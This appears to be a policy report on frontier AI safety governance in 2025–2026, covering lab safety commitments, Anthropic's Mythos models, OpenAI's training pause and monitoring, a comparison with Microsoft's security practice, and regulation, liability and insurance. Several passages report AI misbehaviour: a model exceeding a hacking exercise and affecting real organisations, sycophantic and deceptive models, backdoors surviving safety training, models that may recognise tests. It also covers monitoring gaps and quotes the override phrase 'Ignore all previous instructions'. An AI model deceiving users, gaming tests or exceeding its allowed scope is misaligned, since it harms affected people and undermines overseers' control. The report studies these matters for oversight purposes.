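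The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between Amodei and McCandlish. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. The SDL similarly let senior executives overrule Microsoft's security advisers. Anthropic's officer has more formal power than those advisers had, because he shares the final decision. But he also helped found the company, so he may find it harder than an outsider would to hold back its products.

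### If a rival moves first

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote it. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the fourth threshold in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
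- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is probably when a lab would lose the most by delaying. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This worry is reasonable, but every lab that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them stops, even if all would prefer a general pause. The argument also depends on one lab's pause hardly slowing the others, which is uncertain when labs copy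 each other's methods.

In its piece *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thought that being honest about constraints was better on balance than keeping commitments a company would not follow. It worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might lower its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so part of the difference comes from a change in what OpenAI rates, but the exception for rivals did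 loosen its policy. Google wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### Which commitments became looser or tighter

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Manipulation no longer a tracked risk | Looser |
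| April 2025 | OpenAI | Lower safeguards possible if a rival releases first | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to delay depends on competitors | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer | Tighter |
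| July 2026 | Anthropic | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tool-based tests of its strongest models | Tighter |

Most of the looser rules concern what a company must do before it goes ahead, and most of the tighter ones concern what it must disclose. Outsiders can therefore see more of the decision than they could in 2024, but they have fewer firm promises to hold the companies to. GovAI points out that the new disclosures still rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

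Loosening a safety rule can improve it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, and that it lengthened the interval between tests because the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise describes that year's revision as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthening the requirements for safeguards.

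Manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) wrote this framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own decisions.

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and attackers could have used it against flaws that nobody had patched. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations that could use it to repair important software first.

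None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so the policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic still gave up sales to the general public because of the risk of cyberattacks. The decision was easier because the selected organisations could still become paying customers and the announcement advertised the model's capabilities.

The next version, Mythos 5, followed in June. Before its release, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but needed more time and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

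Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the model's hacking skills with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Models that Anthropic releases to everyone, such as Fable 5, have those safeguards. The incident supports Anthropic's caution about releasing such abilities without safeguards, but it also shows that a model can do harm during testing, before release.

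A company that restricts sales of a model can still use it internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by July Anthropic had another internal model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to sell. If such a model helps to build its successor, the decision to use it internally may matter more than the decision to release it.

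### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI held back a release and also interrupted training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that threshold could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

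Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each project separately. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It postponed its largest planned training run while it tested smaller ones for signs of unsafe behaviour. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical abilities and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

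OpenAI's new monitoring uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

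OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. In mid-August many projects with Astra were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI's two-week pause of its main training method is the closest parallel so far to Microsoft's halt in 2002. Both companies stopped important work for weeks after an embarrassing incident, then resumed it under stricter controls. By November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public. The evidence for the pause comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking careful after the incident. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a less disruptive step.

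OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover some training and other activity that used tools, because it had focused on what it considered most dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the earlier system and found gaps. OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

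### Filters that Anthropic left off

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Those classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of these conversations at 133 million, or about 400,000 a day.

Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that document, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The new rating was still no higher than "low". Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the chance that one of them was trying to build a weapon was probably small.

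The gap looks like an oversight, not a decision to save time or money. Nobody seems to have checked whether a required safeguard was running everywhere it should. Microsoft made a similar mistake with the signing key that still worked two years after it was due to expire. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other lapses from the same document, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these lapses, since outsiders could hardly have found them, and a lab that publishes less may have had as many.

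### What outsiders found

The broadest comparison of AI companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 of them on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores depend on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this would also have scored zero.

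In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as low. The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently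 ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it removed nothing.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that it had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR's conclusions have been critical enough to suggest that its social ties have not silenced it.

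METR got better access for its next study, between August and October. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself. It wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks than between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, report these estimates:

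| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times |
| Other assumptions about the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish agreed that this made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it also serves the company's interest in keeping its lead.

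Anthropic's fourth threshold is a doubling of the pace. Its public report in August estimated that AI had less than doubled it. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the pace was already 1.97 times the old one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

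On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its policy now requires an outside review whenever a risk report on such models leaves out important information, but it does not require Anthropic to stop. The company would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards, and neither seems to be true.

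## How far does AI safety resemble software security?

AI safety closely resembles software security when an outsider attacks a model, but much less so when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Microsoft could find a faulty line of code, correct it and show that the correction worked. A lab whose model deceives users can make the deception rarer, but it can't yet show that the tendency is gone. Labs also have more rivals than Microsoft had, and their worst accidents may happen without an earlier warning like the Code Red worm.

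### Repairing a buffer overrun

In December 2006 the security company Determina told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows loaded animated cursors, such as the turning hourglass. A cursor file has a 36-byte header and states the header's length, but Windows did not check this length. Determina's test file gave a length of 88 bytes, and Windows copied all 88 into a space for 36. An attacker could use such a file, on a web page or in an e-mail, to run code with the user's privileges.

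Microsoft had fixed this mistake in 2005 by adding a length check, but only to one of the two routines that contained it. That routine examined only the first header in a file. Determina's *Windows Animated Cursor Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) explains that a file with a correct first header and an overlong second one still reached the other routine. Microsoft then added the same check to that routine, so that it stops if the length is not 36 bytes. It released the patch on 3 April 2007, 104 days after the report. Ferrie (2007), in *ANI-hilate this week*, would have preferred to remove the faulty code and always copy exactly 36 bytes.

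Anyone who reads the repaired routine can see that an overlong header no longer reaches the buffer. This holds for every possible cursor file, including untested ones, but it doesn't show that the rest of Windows is safe. The 2005 repair was just as sound in the one routine it covered.

Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* reports Howard's account of why Microsoft had missed the flaw. The code scanner gave this kind of copying a very low priority, because flagging it would have caused too many false alarms. The fuzzing files never had a second header. The /GS check did not protect the routine, which lacked the kind of buffer the compiler looked for. Randomised memory didn't help, because Windows caught the error after a wrong guess and carried on, so an attacker could keep guessing. Microsoft then improved the fuzzing tools for all its products and began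 to reconsider when /GS should apply.

### Correcting a model that deceives

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company blamed how it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change the training and the model's standing instructions. Restoring an earlier version was quick, but it only works if an earlier version lacks the fault.

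In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a similar fault from two openly available models. They instructed each model to please the user, who then stated a false belief. In one case, the model's reasoning included the right answer about where Concorde was assembled, then settled on agreeing with the user's wrong guess. An answer counted as deceptive only if the same model did not make that claim when asked neutrally. By this measure, one model deceived the user on 50 per cent of the test questions and the other on 67 per cent.

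They could not just delete something, because the model still needs the fact it is hiding and still has to follow instructions. One method was to train the models to give the same answers under pressure as they would without it. Deception fell to 2.5 per cent in one model and 0.7 per cent in the other, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But the models had also learned to ignore legitimate instructions. Each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, down from 28 and 27. One model had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but after training it obeyed only 20 per cent of the time.

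A better method trained the models to acknowledge the pressure and answer honestly anyway, and also included examples of instructions they should follow. Deception fell to 2.5 per cent in one model, which kept 25 of the secrets, and to 1.0 per cent in the other, which kept 28.

The 1.0 per cent figure for this repair comes from 3 deceptive answers to 286 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 per cent, and the result covers only questions of that kind. The researchers tested the simpler method under a different kind of pressure, in which the model played a role that gave it a reason to lie. The method only halved the lying in that test, from 44 to 21 per cent in one model and from 35 to 18 per cent in the other.

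The repair was also easy to undo. After ten short training steps on deceptive answers, the deception rates, counted automatically, were 79 and 59 per cent, compared with 63 and 71 per cent before the repair. Similar training made the original models deceive on only 31 and 44 per cent of the questions they had answered honestly, so the repaired models seem to have kept much of the old tendency. This is a harsher test than anyone applies to a software patch, which the owner of a Windows computer can also uninstall. The ease of undoing the repair matters most for models that anybody can download and retrain.

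A model that hides its behaviour would be harder still to correct. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviour that appeared only after a certain trigger. Standard safety training did not remove it, and training against attacks taught the model to conceal it better. *Rift* (2026) is more encouraging. In its experiments, small models invented lies in a bluffing game, and a measure of their internal activity distinguished every lie from a true answer. Telling the models to hide their deception made no difference. But the test covered only 35 facts, and detecting a model's lies does not remove its tendency to lie.

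### Can anyone count the faults?

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that some government security specialists think AI flaws can be listed in the CVE catalogue with other software flaws, because systems built on language models are still software. This works well for mistakes in the code around a model, but less well for learned behaviour. NIST's *CVE-2007-0038 Detail* describes the cursor flaw as a single mistake found in several versions of Windows, whereas deception is measured as a rate that changes with the questions and the person judging the answers. When Tang and Khanna rechecked 60 answers that their automatic test had passed, all from the original models, they found that 25 were deceptive.

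Software security has never had good measures either, as the disputes over Microsoft's bulletin counts showed. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Microsoft Research that measures of what works are "very, very hard to come by".

Testing alone can't prove that software is secure or that an AI model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, point out that the number of paths through a program grows exponentially. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible paths. Testers can try only a few of them and have to assume that the rest are similar. They have to do the same with the prompts people might give a model.

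Software engineers can supplement tests with careful design and mathematical proof. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) cites estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines in ordinary professional code and 0.01 in NASA's most critical software. A NASA program of 400,000 lines would have about 4 bugs instead of 6,000 to 20,000, at a cost of $30 million a year. Williams-King and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that existing methods don't provide them because a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

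### Attackers, customers and the model itself

The resemblance is strongest for attacks from outside. A buffer overrun lets an attacker pass off data as instructions. Williams-King and colleagues see the same weakness in language models, which receive the operator's instructions and the user's text as one stream. For 22 months, users of OpenAI's models could get past the operator's instructions by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". In 2002, Schneier and Shostack asked Microsoft to separate data from program code, and AI developers have not yet managed the equivalent separation.

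AI safety differs from software security in how it treats customers. The SDL protected customers from attackers, but it did not try to stop them from using Windows to write a virus. AI labs do try to stop customers from using a model to make a weapon, so they have to refuse some of their users' requests.

Khlaaf argues that security protects a system from threats in its surroundings, while safety means preventing the system from causing harm. A model could resist every attack and still do harm while working as its developers intended. She therefore thinks threat models should not be the main tool, and prefers methods from fields such as aviation. Those methods start by defining the conditions in which a system should work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. A general chatbot has no such defined conditions, which in her view makes its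 overall risk impossible to assess. She would still use threat models for attacks, as one part of a wider safety assessment.

The model may also be the adversary. Williams-King and colleagues compare such a model to malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's simulated computer and, if so, does nothing harmful. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is released. Microsoft's reviewers never had this problem, because Windows did not behave differently during a Final Security Review.

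### Warnings, products and rivals

The worms of 2001 and 2003 did visible damage that Microsoft and its customers survived. The GPT-4o update was a similar warning because users noticed within days and OpenAI could reverse it. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon might cause irreversible harm the first time.

Safety work can improve an AI product more directly than security work improved Windows. In a common method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the lab uses it to train the first. Spelda and Stritecky consider this method good for product development, because it makes a model follow instructions, but they don't think it can guarantee safety. The GPT-4o update shows that a change users like may not make a model safer. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released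 it because users in trials liked it. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes to how companies train models.

Microsoft could delay Windows fairly safely because it dominated the market, but AI labs have many rivals. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Still, Microsoft was not careful about security in the 1990s, even though it was dominant, and security slipped again as a priority when the company was chasing Amazon in the cloud. The labs' position today is closer to that of Microsoft's cloud business than to that of Windows in 2002.

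### Attempts to transfer the methods

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes using three kinds of security framework together: a list of essential activities, a set of safety tasks for each stage of development, and a catalogue of attackers' methods. The SDL is one of its models for the stage-by-stage approach. The paper recommends that labs do more safety work early, for example by removing research on dangerous pathogens from the training data, because it is very hard to make a trained model forget. It also examines the promises that leading labs made to the White House in July 2023, and finds little on reviews before release or monitoring afterwards. The labs' safety frameworks have since filled some of that gap.

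They warn that many of the SDL's tasks do not carry over to AI. For instance, a code scanner can find bugs in the program that trains a model, but not in the model itself. They also extend the catalogue of attackers' methods to cover the harm people could do with a model, which partly meets Khlaaf's objection.

Later work is divided. Williams-King and colleagues also want safety built in from the start. They compare today's safety training to adding security to the internet after it was built, and predict that attackers will keep winning until labs change their approach. Cisco (2025) combined security threats and harmful outputs in one framework. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that ordinary security practices suit particular AI products, but that developers of the most advanced models should document the whole training process, including unexpected behaviour.

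Spelda and Stritecky worry that such practices make safety claims look better supported than they are. Companies can't guarantee safety with the tools they have, so in this view they rely on visible routines instead. One of these is red teaming, where people try to provoke harmful answers. It has no fixed method, so a company can choose the testers, the dangers they look for and how much to publish. Spelda and Stritecky repeat other researchers' warning that it can become "security theater". They also think President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, accepted these methods as sufficient, but a government can require a test without believing it is enough.

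Spelda and Stritecky's main warning is sound. Anthropic published its filters against biological weapons as a safeguard, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The same criticism applies to Microsoft, whose Final Security Reviews passed products with flaws that lasted for years. Spelda and Stritecky suggest using small models for single tasks, such as matching candidates to jobs, because they are easier to test. That may suit many businesses, but it would not make the general models that labs are competing to build any safer.

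### What the differences change

Two differences weaken the lesson from Microsoft. Much of the SDL depends on engineers being able to read the product's code, which lets them ban a risky function, scan for a known mistake and turn one flaw into a rule for the whole company. Labs have no equally reliable way to do this for learned behaviour, so the same tasks would probably achieve less at a lab than they did at Microsoft. Labs also face stronger competition than Microsoft did, so a lab that paused development for two months would run a greater risk of losing customers.

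Microsoft prioritized security over features without good ways to measure security, so the lack of good ways to measure AI safety weakens the lesson only a little. Misuse by customers mainly adds work that Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) never covered.

Other differences are reasons to act sooner. Microsoft repaired Windows XP after worms had spread, while people were using it. A lab may not get a warning it can survive, and it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. If later training only hides a bad tendency, the choice of training data and rewards matters more, and a lab makes that choice long before any final review. Tests are also likely to be most reliable while models are still bad at recognising them, so a lab that postpones this work may have less reliable evidence to work with.

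## Which outside pressures could make AI labs put safety first?

Safety laws and legal liability could put the most pressure on AI labs, because they can make a careless release more expensive for every lab. So far neither is strong enough. The laws that apply in December 2026 mostly make labs publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and American fines are tiny compared with what a lab could gain by releasing a model early. Insurers, customers and outside researchers can add pressure, but without common rules, some of the burden falls only on labs that were already careful.

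### Why both labs release

Suppose labs A and B have each built a powerful new model. Each can release it now or spend six more months making it safer. The table shows hypothetical profits, in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 10 |
| A releases | A earns 10, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If lab B delays, lab A earns 10 by releasing and 6 by delaying. If B releases, A earns 4 by releasing and 1 by delaying. So whatever B does, A earns more by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both release and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had delayed and avoided accidents that put customers off. A promise to delay doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking it.

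If a government charges any lab that releases early a penalty of 5, releasing early earns a lab 5 when the other lab delays and loses it 1 when the other also releases early. Delaying still earns 6 or 1 in those two cases, so both labs delay. In this example, any penalty above 4 works if the labs are sure they will have to pay it. If the government catches only one early release in four, the penalty has to be above 16.

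Real labs differ from those in the example because there are more of them, they compete repeatedly, and they care about more than profit. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview even though no rule required it to. But its promise to delay now depends on its competitors, as the example would predict. To work, a penalty also has to reach every serious competitor, and a lab that does no business where the rule applies can ignore the rule.

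### Safety laws

| Law | Does it apply yet? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

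The EU started enforcing parts of the AI Act on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). It has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). These rules concern uses such as screening job applicants, so the delay does not excuse a lab from its duties for a general-purpose model.

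CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found the same four duties in all of them. A developer has to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce them and publish the framework, sometimes with parts removed. These duties let a regulator enforce a lab's voluntary framework, but they add little to what the largest labs already do. CSIS found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the newer state bills leave that requirement out.

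New York also weakened its fines before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original limits were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. A lab that expects to earn more than $3 million from breaking the law would still profit after paying the highest fine. A federal draft from June 2026 proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Six months of fines for one violation would total about $180 million, far below the $4 billion in the example. A European fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue could reach $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a model off the market, which may worry a lab more than the fine.

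A power to block a release works better than a fine, because a lab that cannot release early cannot earn the extra profit. Three bills before Congress would create one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the labs | Set binding standards, allow limits on how fast abilities grow, and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
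| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would be the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. That is a long delay given that Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in only two months.

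Congress has passed none of these bills, and the proposals keep changing. A House bill unveiled in July, after an OpenAI model hacked into another system, would have let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three bills in the table would override stronger state laws.

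How well a power to block works depends on the agency that uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for a federal centre that would test every advanced model before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed centre would hardly slow anyone down. New York will partly address this problem by making large developers pay for the office that supervises them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

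The testers' independence is harder to secure than their funding. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked staff at the federal testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its own offices. An administration that wanted a model released, or wanted to punish the company behind it, could then pressure the testers.

### Voluntary audits

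In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Microsoft is not among the six. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines: each company is to hire an outside auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

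Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the agreement a positive step in many ways, and it does give each lab some assurance that its competitors will pay for an audit too. But each lab chooses its own auditor, and the agreement leaves open who checks the auditors, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people who sell audits and could gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real. It is worse than in Anderson's used-car example, because a car buyer wants a good car, while a lab that only wants a certificate may prefer a lenient auditor.

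Legislators have hesitated to require audits. California and New York dropped the requirement from their bills, while Illinois kept it in a law it approved in 2026. The June federal draft called for two audits a year but would have protected auditors from liability. This protection could make auditors more willing to report problems, but it would also remove one reason to search for them thoroughly.

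### Legal liability

Liability makes a lab pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. If an early release has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs others $500 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion. If the lab had to pay for all of the harm, liability would work like the penalty of 5 in the two-lab example, and no regulator would have to decide in advance which models are safe.

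The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If paying $100 billion would bankrupt the lab, the accident costs it only $1 billion on average, and it releases the model anyway. Liability therefore suits harms that a lab can afford to pay for, while rarer and larger disasters need a rule that applies before release.

EU law has let consumers claim for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. An updated directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault. Victims will still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can ease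 that burden in technically complex cases.

The directive leaves several gaps. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose agent wastes their savings can't claim compensation under it. If a shop or bank put its brand on the agent, it may have to pay the claim itself and then recover the money from the lab. A producer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Labs might use this defence often, since they can't predict everything a model will do.

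Another gap concerns accidents before release, such as the British test in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for an AI liability law after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal. The European Parliament is divided. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

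In the United States, courts are applying older law to AI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google announcement. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a court accepted the second claim, it would attach a financial penalty to the choice in the two-lab example. In May 2025 a Florida judge allowed a similar case to proceed against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. The company later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling for other courts to follow.

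The evidence that liability changes behaviour comes mostly from other industries, such as banking in Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud. Banks could learn from the many disputes they saw, but an AI lab may have no comparable experience with the worst accidents.

### Insurers

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless labs more. In 2001, one insurer charged users of Microsoft's web server more, but other insurers did not follow.

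Many insurers seem to prefer avoiding AI risks to pricing them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion puts some pressure on a company because the company must then bear the risk itself. But it also removes the outside expert who would have inspected the company's safeguards, and it does nothing for victims if the company can't pay.

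Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have little loss data for advanced AI. They might reward measures that are easy to check, such as a written policy, even if those measures prevent few accidents. A large lab can also go without insurance.

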